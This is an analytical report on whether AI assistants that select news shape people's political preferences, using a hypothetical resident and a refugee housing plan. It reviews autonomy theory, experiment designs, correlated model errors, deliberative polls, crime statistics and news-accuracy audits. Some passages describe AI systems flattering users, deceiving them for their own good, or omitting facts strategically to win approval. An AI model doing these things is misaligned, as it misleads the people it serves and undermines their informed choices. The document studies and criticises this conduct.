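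2. Her lack of resistance wasn't due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Quante (2012) explains in *Autonomous by default* that the historical part of Christman's account also covers how a person acquired her beliefs. This matters because an assistant influences the resident mainly through her beliefs.

To apply the test, the council could show her a record of how the assistant chose her articles. Suppose it picked the ones she was most likely to read to the end, and she says she would never have accepted this if she had known. Her letter then fails the test, and she has a reason to reconsider it. The council doesn't have to know how dangerous refugee sites are, and her letter can pass whether it is welcoming or hostile. This makes the test attractive to anyone who doesn't want officials to decide which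 preferences are good.

It is unclear, though, how much she has to know about the process. If she sees only what the assistant showed her, a month of true and relevant articles, she will probably find nothing to object to. If she also has to see what it left out, she will learn about the town forty miles away, and her verdict will depend on the facts the test was supposed to do without. An intermediate option is to describe the selection rule to her. That would reveal a rule that favours gripping stories, but not that a sensible rule had missed something important.

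A resident's verdict on the process could also come from her assistant. If she has read for a year that the assistant is balanced, she may approve of anything it did. Christman sets out the general objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003). A manipulated or oppressed person's judgements about her own desires may be as tainted as the desires. Those judgements then need a test of their own, which threatens an infinite regress. The usual reply is to put conditions on the person's reflection, such as being free of distorting factors or having an acceptable history.

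Christman's second condition rules out influences that inhibit self-reflection. This works for hypnosis or a drug that stops people thinking clearly, but less well for selected facts. The resident may be fully able to reflect, and may reflect carefully on the material she has. A defender could count one-sided information as something that inhibits self-reflection, but would then need to say how one-sided is too much, which again requires knowing what a fair selection is.

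Mele points out that the conditions apply only to reflection while the desire was developing. A resident who reached her view sensibly ten years ago and has ignored all evidence since would therefore pass. Mele reports that Christman told him he also wanted to require minimal rationality in the present, a requirement that seems right.

Other philosophers would drop the requirement about origins. *Autonomy and History* describes Mikhail Valdman's view that a desire is autonomous if the person has made it her own by deliberately deciding that it is worth keeping and acting on. The resident has probably done that. But if this were enough for her letter to count as informed, an assistant could meet the standard by persuading her thoroughly. *Autonomy and History* itself argues that both approaches demand too much, since many autonomous desires have neither a proper origin nor such a decision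 behind them.

A standard that demands too much would do harm. Christman, in *Autonomy, Self Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, raises the problem that requirements of self-reflection appear to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry separates ideal autonomy, which few people may ever reach, from the basic autonomy that gives most adults equal political standing and protects them from paternalism. A council that threw out every letter with an AI-selected history would be treating its residents a bit like children. If the history is bad, the council should fault the assistant and let the resident write again.

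### Let people set their own conditions

The resident could also decide for herself what counts as being well informed. Franklin and colleagues provide the best support for this by pointing out that conditions such as full information and calm reflection are themselves meta-preferences, or preferences about preferences. They also describe "preference-change preferences", which concern how one's preferences form. Someone might accept learning and deliberate self-improvement as ways of changing her mind but reject subliminal messages, even if she would like the result.

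The resident could therefore give the assistant her own instructions, with no official telling her how to think. She could tell it to show her the best case against her current view, to include the base rate with every report of a crime, and to let her meet some refugees before she writes.

Her assistant can influence her views about good information too, so the same circularity arises one level up, though it may be weaker there. A rule such as "show me the best case against my view" doesn't depend on what she believes about refugees, so it's not obvious how a month of alarming articles about them would change it. She could also choose her rules before the council announced the plan, when neither she nor the assistant knew which side the rules would help. She might then be stuck with rules she chose carelessly, so she should be able to change them, preferably after a delay.

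Conflicts between levels are harder. Franklin and colleagues give the example of people with racist instincts they wish they didn't have. In a footnote, they say that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Suppose the resident mildly wishes she were less fearful and strongly wants the barracks to stay empty. Somebody has to weigh the two, and Franklin and colleagues offer no formula for doing so. If the council's AI does the weighing, it regains much of the control that this repair was supposed to remove.

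She could also choose conditions that leave her uninformed, such as telling her assistant not to show her how things went in other towns. If the council accepts her conditions, the letter it calls informed rests on less information than her neighbours have. If it refuses, it overrules her on something it promised to leave to her. Accepting seems right for a choice that mainly affects her own life. But the refugee plan also affects two hundred people who had no say in her conditions, which gives the council a reason to insist on a minimum level of information.

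### Requirements that preferences can't override

Kazeev and Phan propose such a minimum for AI systems. They argue that developers shouldn't train AI to match people's preferences, because people often reward flattery over correction even when they say they value honesty. They think an AI should instead pursue competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It should never break these limits to win approval or get better results, and it should refuse if it can't help within them. Beyond this minimum, it can adapt to people's different values.

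The limits also rule out well-meant deception. Kazeev and Phan point out that an AI that aims only at good outcomes would learn to lie to people for their benefit, for example by exaggerating how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it. An assistant that hid real crimes to make the resident more generous would violate the same limits.

How far an honesty rule limits curation depends on which omissions it counts as dishonest. Kazeev and Phan's definition covers answers that the AI makes "strategically incomplete" to win approval. The assistant would therefore break the rule if it left out the town forty miles away because the resident wouldn't like hearing about it, but not if its search never found the article. Kazeev and Phan also allow "framing, emphasis, staging of information" where candour and a good outcome conflict, so the assistant could describe the refugees as one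 newcomer for every sixty residents or as four full coaches, and could choose which report she reads first. The floor therefore rules out the worst forms of curation but leaves the assistant a lot of room to influence her.

Their discussion of legal limits contains a more useful idea. When a law requires an AI to leave something out, as European rules on the "right to be forgotten" can, they want the AI to disclose that the law affected its answer, if it is allowed to. A developer could extend this to ordinary curation by having the assistant add a line such as "I left out thirty-four of the forty articles I found, mostly reports from towns where nothing happened". The resident would then know that the six articles she saw weren't a fair sample, though she still wouldn't know what the search had missed.

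Critics may say that the floor is a product of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan accept that any defence of it comes from some tradition, but reply that each requirement can be checked against something other than popular opinion. Forecasting scores can test accuracy, for example, and comparing what an AI asserts with the probabilities it assigns internally can test honesty. This reply is good for accuracy but weaker for competence, which they would measure by outcomes. They say that the user's goal decides which outcome matters, and that choosing between contested goals is a legitimate disagreement about values. In the refugee case, the council is still trying to find out what its goal is.

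The floor can't replace informed preferences, then, because it doesn't determine what the town should do. A resident who knows that the refugees are harmless and still wants them to live elsewhere breaks none of its rules. According to Kazeev and Phan, coherent extrapolated volition already presupposes accuracy and competence when it refers to what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. That seems the right way to use the floor. It is part of what makes a preference informed, and nobody's preferences can remove it.

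Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and give up preferences as the target. They call informed preferences a partial solution, because people's values can change without becoming better or worse informed. Someone who takes up painting may come to care about things she once ignored, without correcting any mistake. They propose that the people an AI affects should negotiate norms suited to its social role, and that the AI should follow those norms. A good assistant, as they describe it, stays uncertain about what its user wants, lets her values develop without manipulating them, and respects other people's interests.

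The town might agree that any assistant informing people about a public decision must present the best evidence for each side and say how it chose that evidence. An assistant that did this would meet the standard whether the resident ended up for or against the plan, and slanting its selection of articles to change her mind wouldn't help it do so.

Whether the norm is fair depends on who agreed to it. Residents, the council and the assistant's maker would probably all have a say. The refugees have at least as much at stake, but they don't live in the town yet. Kazeev and Phan also warn that people with bad values may write them into the norms, and that those values would then seem to be endorsed because the procedure was followed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask for norms that the maker of a system can justify to everyone affected, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. That would give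 the refugees a strong claim, but somebody would still have to decide which rejections are reasonable.

The negotiators also need information. If they learned about refugees from assistants that emphasized crime, they may agree that assistants should always mention crime in articles about refugees, and the norm would preserve the slant that produced it. Negotiators can reduce this risk by agreeing on general rules before they know which decision will come up. People who disagree about refugees could still agree that each side should choose half of the reading. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly say that people will find it much easier to agree on principles than on a ranking of every outcome.

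Where no actual agreement exists, they suggest following the norms people would agree to. This saves a lot of negotiation, but someone has to predict what people would accept. The models' poor performance with three Reddit comments is a reason not to leave that prediction to an AI alone.

### Which repairs break the circle?

The repairs differ in whether they remove the circular definition, in which the AI's own briefing helps define its target, and in how far they let the council or an AI overrule the resident.

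| Repair | Does it remove the definitional circle? | What remains | Cost to people's own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie "informed" to the facts | Yes | Finding the facts and what she would make of them | High if someone predicts her answer, low if she gets the facts and answers herself |
| Require stability across curators | Only if stability is evidence of the informed preference, not its definition | Gaps the curators share, and who certifies them | High if the council ignores unstable preferences |
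| Judge the history | Not if the AI shaped her view of the process | How much of the process she must see | High if a bad history disqualifies her, low if she can reconsider |
| Let people set the conditions | No, but it weakens the circle if she sets general rules early | Weighing her conditions against her other preferences | Lowest, unless she has to accept a minimum |
| Accuracy and honesty floor | Yes, for what outside evidence can test | Emphasis, framing and accidental omissions | Low, though people can't choose to be flattered |
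| Agreed norms for the role | Yes, if people can agree without relying on the AI's account | Who takes part and what they know | Moderate, since she has a say but must accept the result |

Only the factual definition makes the resident's informed preference independent of every curator, so a council that wants an informed-preference standard should start with that definition. The council would still need evidence of what her informed preference is, and the other repairs can help provide it. If she remains opposed after three unrelated briefings, the council has some reason to think she would remain opposed after learning the missing facts. The council also has a reason to doubt the letter if she objects to how the assistant chose her articles.

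The council could use that evidence either to correct her letter or to decide what to show her next. Correcting it would be quicker and, with a good enough prediction, might produce the right answer, but the council would be counting an opinion she never expressed. Showing her the missing article and asking her to write again would take longer and require someone to have found the article, but it would leave the decision with her.

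## How could one test whether an AI's selection has moved people's preferences?

A council could test whether an assistant changes residents' preferences on average by giving residents different sources and comparing their letters. It could also show people what they missed, or check their beliefs against official figures. The resident's letter can't show whether her assistant changed her mind, because nobody knows what she would have written after reading different articles.

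### Learning about the plan without AI

In the simplest design, the council asks several hundred residents for their views on the barracks, then randomly assigns each of them to one of two groups. For a month, one group gets its information through an AI assistant, while the other uses newspapers, the library and conversations with people they know. Everyone then answers the same questions again. Because the groups were assigned at random, if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference in sources caused it.

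Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, ran a similar trial in the UK, but with short research sessions instead of a month. Each person researched two of four topics (immigration, criminal justice, climate change and COVID-19), with 584 people using a chatbot and 563 using a search engine. Before and after, they rated their agreement with true and false statements on a seven-point scale. Agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points in the chatbot group and 0.08 in the search group. Agreement with false statements fell by 0.18 points in the chatbot group and 0.10 in the search group. The researchers found no statistical evidence of a real difference between the groups.

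This is good news about accuracy, but weaker evidence about preferences. Researching a topic also moved people towards progressive views on it, by almost the same amount in both groups. The facts may favour those views, or chatbots and search engines may share a slant. The design can't distinguish between these explanations because it compares the two groups with each other, not with their informed preferences.

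In a follow-up with 1,711 people, telling GPT-4o to be persuasive or to flatter people's existing beliefs made no detectable difference. That is surprising, given how much Hackenburg and colleagues shifted people's views with similar instructions. One possible reason is that the persuasive model argued for a randomly chosen side, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out. A council should therefore record which way each briefing leaned and analyse the two directions separately.

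It also needs enough people. If d is the shift it hopes to detect, in standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely answers vary), each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size (80% power). For d = 0.25, roughly the effect that Xu and colleagues found on attitudes, n is about 250. Halving the shift quadruples the number, to about 1,000 per group. By the same formula, a study with groups as large as those of Luettgau and colleagues could reliably detect a shift of about 0.17.

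### Swapping the curator

A council could also vary who selects the information. It would divide residents at random into three groups, give each group a briefing from a different curator (assistant A, assistant B or a newspaper editor), and ask all three curators only to inform. If the groups' letters differed on average, that would mean at least one curator had misled its readers, as with the two opposed search summaries.

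The British trial included a small swap of this kind, in which 192 people used GPT-4o, 211 used Claude and 181 used Mistral. The pattern of beliefs was similar in all three groups, but with groups that small, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.28 standard deviations or more.

*Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News* compares curators more directly. The study audited 592,008 articles returned by 80,640 political queries in 11 countries, and randomly assigned 922 people in the United States and India to one of four ways of retrieving news. GPT-4o retrieved less relevant and more controversial articles than Google News did. People who used GPT-4o reported learning more but were worse at spotting misinformation. The study is about knowledge, not preferences, but it suggests that a council may get unreliable answers if it asks residents whether they feel well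 informed.

Other swaps change more than the selection. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of four models, but told every model to argue for a position. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) comes closer. Its chatbots could search only left-leaning or only right-leaning news sites, but the researchers also told each one to express its side's principles. To isolate selection, a council would have to change only the articles. Word choice may matter less than it seems, since *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) reports that replacing emotive words with moderate synonyms had no detectable effect on how conservative readers judged news from the other side.

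Swapping one assistant for another can't reveal a slant that both share. If assistant A raises residents' concern by 10 points and assistant B raises it by 8, the concern expressed in the residents' letters will differ by only 2 points.

### How many curators are five assistants?

Suppose n assistants each make errors of the same typical size, with variance σ², and any two assistants' errors correlate at r. The variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, whereas with independent errors it would be σ²/n. The n assistants are therefore worth only

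n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Five assistants at r = 0.6 are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 here.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. In one set of 71, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349, the figures were 42% and 13%.

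Kim and colleagues' 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, while r also depends on how often one is wrong and the other right, so the 60% can't be put into the formula as r = 0.6. If two models each get 10% of questions wrong, and both are wrong on 1%, as they would be if their failures were unrelated, then r is zero, even if they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss. In a separate test by Kim and colleagues, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the departures from human ratings correlated at about 0.65.

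Later studies report correlations that do fit the formula. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known.

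| Study | Models | Average r | Worth this many independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Spiro | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 (from the formula) |

People's errors are less alike. Kohli calculates between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes for human annotators, depending on the task, and Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

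Choosing better models may not solve the problem, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones, but independence helps little if the additional judges are bad at the task. A mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority vote was right slightly less often than that of the three leading models (91.5% against 93.3%).

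Some leading models differ. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude's and Gemini's deviations across 62 tasks correlated at 0.12, while the other models' deviations correlated with one another at about 0.90. A council should therefore measure the correlation for the assistants and the task it cares about.

Even an accurate r, the correlation between pairs of models, can underestimate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on mathematics problems. All of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, while the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is rough because it represents only 17 problems. Voting doesn't help much with shared mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, compared with 91% for the best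 single model.

All these studies measure wrong answers or ratings, not omitted articles. To measure omissions, the council could give two assistants the same forty articles and ask each to choose six. If they chose at random, they would share about one article on average. If they share four, their choices correlate at about 0.6. This overlap isn't necessarily a fault, because those four may be the articles that matter most. To count shared errors, someone would have to judge which omitted articles belonged in the briefing.

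### Showing people what they missed

The council could also wait until residents have written their letters, then show them a random sample of the articles that the assistant found but left out. If many residents rewrite their letters, they didn't have adequate information the first time. Unlike the other designs, this one gives residents information they can act on.

In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) asked 1,261 people to make a hypothetical decision about whether to merge or stay separate. One group read all the information, while two other groups each read about half, covering only one side. According to *Think Your Opinion Must Be Right?*, a news report on the study, people with half the information thought they had enough and were more confident in their decision than people who had all of it. They also expected most others to agree with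 them. When the researchers showed them the other side, many were willing to change their minds. An AI assistant that found only one side would leave its users in the same position, although no AI chose the articles in this study.

People may change their answers because they give too much weight to whatever they read last, or because they can guess what the researcher wants. A comparison group that reads everything from the start, in random order, helps check for this. If residents who see the omitted articles late end up with the same views as that group, the order probably didn't matter much. The council should also show several omitted articles together, in case they matter only in combination, like those on the barracks kitchen and the government payment.

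If nobody changes her letter, the assistant's selection may still have moved people's preferences. People who have signed a letter may defend it, and the sample can't include articles that the assistant's search never found.

### Comparing beliefs with official figures

To check beliefs about threats, the council could ask residents a question such as "Of every hundred towns that housed refugees, how many had a serious crime at the site within a year?" and compare the answers with police records, separately for each curator's readers. It then gives a random half of the residents the correct figure and asks everyone for a new letter. The last step matters because some people who misjudge the danger would hold the same view of the plan if they knew the correct figure.

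Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, carried out part of this design. In two nationally representative survey experiments in the United States, on crime rates and vaccine safety, they gave people ChatGPT, Google Search or no help. People who used ChatGPT learned more than those with no help, and about as much as those who used Google. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) measured people's knowledge of issues including crime rates, and their confidence in that knowledge, before and after a conversation with a chatbot. Both studies are about learning, so they leave open whether someone who overestimates a danger because of an AI's selection also comes to think she owes outsiders less.

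An average can hide the effect of selection, as it did in the example of the hundred refugee sites, so the council should ask about particular towns as well as towns in general. It should also check what the records leave out, since police figures miss crimes that nobody reports, including crimes against refugees.

### What developers test instead

AI companies have published tests of political bias, but these tests score a model's answers and don't measure their effect on readers. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives a model pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one prompt is a request for an argument that the Affordable Care Act strengthens American healthcare, and the other is a request for an argument that it weakens it. AI graders check whether the model engages equally well with both, whether it acknowledges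 opposing views and how often it refuses.

The graders can disagree. In a check described in Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts. The graders differed most on Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Anthropic acknowledges that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

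OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* excludes web search from its test because separate systems retrieve and select the sources. This gap matters more for the resident, because those systems choose much of what someone reads about refugees through an assistant that searches the web.

These tests are useful because they can catch a model that argues well for one party and refuses to argue for the other. But a model with a perfect score could still push people's preferences apart, because the resident and her neighbour may word their questions differently and each read only one answer from a balanced pair.

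A balanced answer can also misinform someone who reads all of it. If it gives equal space to refugee sites that had trouble and sites that didn't, the reader may overestimate a rare danger, as the resident did after reading her ten reports. Only a test of what the reader believes afterward would detect this error.

### Why slow effects need long studies

An assistant's small daily influence on people is very hard to detect in a short experiment. In the earlier example, an assistant moves the resident's view by 0.3 points a day on a 100-point scale, and 40% of each day's effect remains after a month. If residents' views have a standard deviation of 25 points, the sample-size formula gives these requirements.

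| Length of study | Total shift by the end | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.3 points | About 109,000 |
| 2 weeks | 3.5 points | About 815 |
| 1 month | 6.0 points | About 275 |
| 3 months | 9.3 points | About 113 |

A longer study thus needs far fewer people, if they stay in it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) gives some idea of what it would cost to keep them. Researchers recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and asked some to stop for a day and others for two weeks. The study was about loneliness rather than political attitudes, but at the same rate, paying 113 people to stop for three months would cost about $59,000.

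Giving up AI doesn't undo what a person has already learned from it. If an assistant had moved people by 10 points, two weeks without it would remove only about 3.5 points. A study of 625 people, split evenly, would probably miss a 3.5-point difference, since the smallest it could reliably detect is about 5.6 points. The people who depend on AI most may also refuse payment to give it up, or drop out, which would leave a comparison group of people whom AI influences less.

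In a long study, researchers have to ask about facts repeatedly, and people may look up the answers to questions they have seen before. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a study of social media feeds, dealt with this by asking about five new headlines in each survey, two or three of them altered to be false.

Existing records can cover longer periods than an experiment. Spiro studied 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards what AI models would later predict, but Spiro found no significant influence from AI after accounting for people's movement towards the truth. The analysis had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it doesn't rule out an influence. Metaculus forecasters are also much more accurate than the models Spiro tested, and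 probably less inclined to defer to them than the resident is.

### When nobody is unexposed

The first design needs people who learn without AI, and they are getting harder to find. Search engines used to provide a reasonable comparison, but many results pages now begin with an AI summary. Agarwal and Sen (2026) had to build a browser extension to remove Google's summaries for some of the more than 1,000 people in their two-week experiment, according to their account in ProMarket. *The AI Overview Just Swallowed the SERP*, a software vendor's blog post about the study, says the summaries appeared on about 41% of searches.

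The extension hides the summary, but it can't remove AI from the rest of a person's life. A resident in the no-AI group may read a newspaper whose editor found the stories with an assistant, or talk to a teacher who prepared a lesson with one. Such indirect exposure masks part of the assistant's influence, just as it distorts a no-AI baseline. If a share c of the influence reaches the no-AI group this way, the experiment needs 1/(1 − c)² times as many people. A study that needed 250 people per group would need nearly 1,600 when c is 60%, and about 25,000 when c is 90%.

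Assigning whole towns instead of individuals would keep neighbours from passing the influence between groups, but people in the same town tend to have similar views. The formula for correlated assistants also applies to residents. If views within a town correlate at 0.05, fifty residents of one town provide about as much information as 14.5 independent residents, so matching the council's 250 residents per group would require about 18 towns per group. All 36 towns would still get the same national news.

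A survey now would record what people think before AI use spreads further, but later changes in their views could have many other causes. Researchers could still swap curators once everyone uses AI, because that test doesn't need a group of people who haven't used it. It would reveal a slant that all the assistants share only if at least one curator found its articles without them.

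## Who can supply information that does not come through the AI?

The council needs at least one curator who found the facts without using an AI assistant, so that it can detect a slant that every assistant shares. That curator would be an independent check, meaning a source or test whose errors don't come from the same system, data or interests as the information it checks. Some institutions already do suitable work for other reasons. Statistics offices count crimes and deaths, reporters visit refugee sites, and people who organise public deliberation have rules for briefing participants fairly. AI now plays some part in all of this work, so the council has to know which parts people still do themselves.

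### Putting residents in a room

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to estimate what the public would think about an issue if people could consider it under good conditions. The poll roughly applies an informed-preference standard to a sample. Organisers survey randomly recruited participants, who then read a briefing paper, discuss it in small groups with a moderator, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the same survey again.

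The organisers select information for the briefing paper, which typically sets out several proposals with arguments for and against each. An advisory committee with members from opposing sides vets the draft. In the resident's town, supporters and opponents of the barracks plan would both read the draft, and either side could insist that it mention the town forty miles away. But someone on the committee would have to know about that town, which is less likely if both sides prepared with the same assistant.

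The best-known case with a control group is America in One Room, which Fishkin, Siu, Diamond and Bradburn (2021) describe in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing five issues, including immigration. A control group answered the same questions without attending. Among the Republicans who attended, the share who thought undocumented immigrants should have to go home before applying to live and work legally in the United States fell from 79% before the weekend to 40% afterwards. Democrats became less keen on some expensive programmes, so the changes didn't all favour one party.

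The study had a control group, so that week's news probably doesn't explain changes this large. But the design can't separate the effect of the facts from the effect of spending three days with people from the other party. The size of the shift doesn't show that the new views were better informed, since a slanted briefing might have moved people just as far, so the reason to trust those views is that the briefing was vetted.

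Citizens' assemblies use similar methods but usually meet for longer and write recommendations. In Ireland, 99 randomly selected citizens heard experts and campaigners on abortion over several weekends and recommended a more liberal law. In the 2018 referendum, about two-thirds of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban. This suggests that the members hadn't moved far from what the public would accept, though the voters weren't a control group because they had also heard arguments during the campaign.

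Cost is the main obstacle for a small town. If 60% of a random group of 50 residents support the plan after deliberating, the margin of error is about 14 points, so the result can't show that most residents would support it if they were informed. With 500 people the margin falls to about 4 points, but the council would have to bring together one in every 24 residents.

### When an AI runs the discussion

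AI could make deliberation much cheaper. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) describes a system called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements that the group might agree on, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system picks one by simulating a vote. The members criticise the winning statement, and the AI revises it.

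More than 5,000 people in Britain took part. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the process than before it. People can test this system's predictions by ranking the statements, but they can't test an AI's prediction of the letter someone would write if informed, because nobody will write that letter.

However, participants received no vetted briefing, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't check facts. If five residents had all read about the barracks through the same assistant, the Habermas Machine could produce a statement that represents all five fairly, even though none of them had seen the missing article. It can help people find out what they agree on, but the council would have to get the facts from somewhere else.

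A related project in Bowling Green, Kentucky, kept more of the process open to inspection. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people proposed ideas for the area's future and voted on one another's proposals, and a tool from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, summarised the results. The votes are recorded separately from the summary, so anyone who suspects that the AI played down an unpopular idea can count the votes. Using AI to moderate or summarise is less risky when people can compare its output with a record it didn't write. A council that uses AI to write a briefing has no such record unless somebody also searched for information without the AI.

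### Counting crimes and deaths

The resident mostly reads about refugee sites where something happened, whereas a victimization survey also counts people to whom nothing happened. Interviewers ask a random sample of people whether anyone has committed a crime against them in the past year or so, and whether they told the police. The United States runs a large survey of this kind, as do England and Wales. In recent years, American victims have said they reported fewer than half of violent crimes, so police records alone would miss much of the danger.

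These surveys can correct beliefs about threats because the interviewers choose whom to ask before they know the answers, whereas an editor or an assistant sees the story before deciding whether to pass it on. A survey therefore gives a quiet year as much weight as a violent one, though an article would rarely report a quiet year.

The surveys have gaps that matter for the barracks. Murder victims can't answer, and the British survey covers private households, so it would not count crimes against refugees living in a barracks. Victims often don't know who attacked them, and even when they do, they may not know whether he was a refugee.

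The samples are also too small to give a reliable estimate for one town. If interviewers speak to one adult in 1,500, they will interview six people in a town with 9,000 adults. Even if one adult in twenty had been a victim, there would be about a 74% chance that none of those six had been. Pooling a thousand such towns that house refugees would give 6,000 interviews and an estimate accurate to within about half a percentage point. The resident could then learn whether towns that house refugees are more dangerous than others, but she still couldn't tell whether her own town is.

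Death records are more complete, since rich countries register nearly every death. During an epidemic, statisticians can compare total deaths with the usual number without relying on doctors' diagnoses. But a town of 12,000 with one murder a year per 100,000 people would average one murder about every eight years, so a few years without one after a site opens prove little. Illness figures also depend on how much testing is done. A town that screens refugees for tuberculosis on arrival will record more cases than one that doesn't, even if the disease is equally common in both.

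All of these figures arrive late, and until they do, the resident has only articles. Someone who answers a survey in March describes crimes going back to the previous March, and the statistics office may then take months to publish the results.

Publishing information doesn't guarantee that anyone's beliefs change. In most years since 1993, most Americans polled by Gallup said that crime had risen nationally, although both police records and victimization surveys show a large fall over the period. And if the resident asks her assistant for the figures, they still come through the AI. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions, including one on support for asylum seekers, to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main misinformation on the more sensitive topics. But the chatbots sometimes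 presented outdated information as current, or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

Statistics offices use AI too. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, uses machine learning to sort written descriptions of workplace injuries into categories. This is fairly safe because staff can check the categories by recoding a sample of the original descriptions by hand.

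### Reporters, and the assistants that use their work

A reporter who visits one barracks can tell the resident how things went there, which she can't learn from national figures. But if the resident gets the reporter's work through an assistant, the assistant can change it before she reads it.

One of the largest tests of this is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants 30 news questions in 14 languages, and told the assistants to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether they separated opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions. The journalists didn't know which assistant had written each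 answer, according to DW, a German broadcaster that took part.

They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and some kind of problem in 81%.

| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini's sourcing raises the total considerably; the other three average about 34%. Results also varied with the question. 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

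The context rating matters most to the resident, because a journalist could mark down an accurate answer for leaving something out. Journalists found significant problems of this kind in 14% of answers. That may be too low, since they could only notice omissions they knew about. On the other hand, their employers compete with AI assistants for readers and benefit if the assistants do badly.

The test is also out of date. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% in an earlier round to 37%, and newer models may do better still. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) describes a Polish repeat of the test, presented in January 2026, with similar results. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the broadcasters' own campaigners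 were still citing the 2025 figures in July.

Even accurate summaries could weaken journalism as a check. If an assistant summarises a report from the town forty miles away, the newspaper pays for the trip and may get no visitors in return. InfoCom's *Ο BEREC εντοπίζει κινδύνους για το ανοιχτό διαδίκτυο από την AI* (2026) covers a draft report in which BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, says that AI systems depend on good content but weaken the incentives to produce it.

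There is less evidence on how much income publishers have lost, and much of it comes from publishers. The Financial Times has reported a fall of 25% to 30% in readers arriving from search, according to the EBU and BBC. AI summaries may not explain all of that fall. Reuters' *Italy's media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools* (2026) reports that, after a complaint from Italian newspaper publishers, the country's communications regulator asked the European Commission in April 2026 to assess Google's AI search tools. Users say that since they began using AI, they visit news sites only slightly less but use search engines much less.

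Newspapers can lose trust as well as money. In BBC research, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. An assistant's mistakes in summarizing a newspaper could therefore make the resident less willing to believe that newspaper, even though it might have corrected those mistakes.

Some newsrooms have built their own assistants. ChatEurope (2026), a project of European media companies, reports on a chatbot that answers only from articles in a database compiled by editors, with links to each source. It received nearly 89,700 messages in 16 months. Although editors choose the articles, the model still selects what to pass on from them. The team started with the fastest language model available, but its answers left out details from the articles, so they switched to a slower, more capable one.

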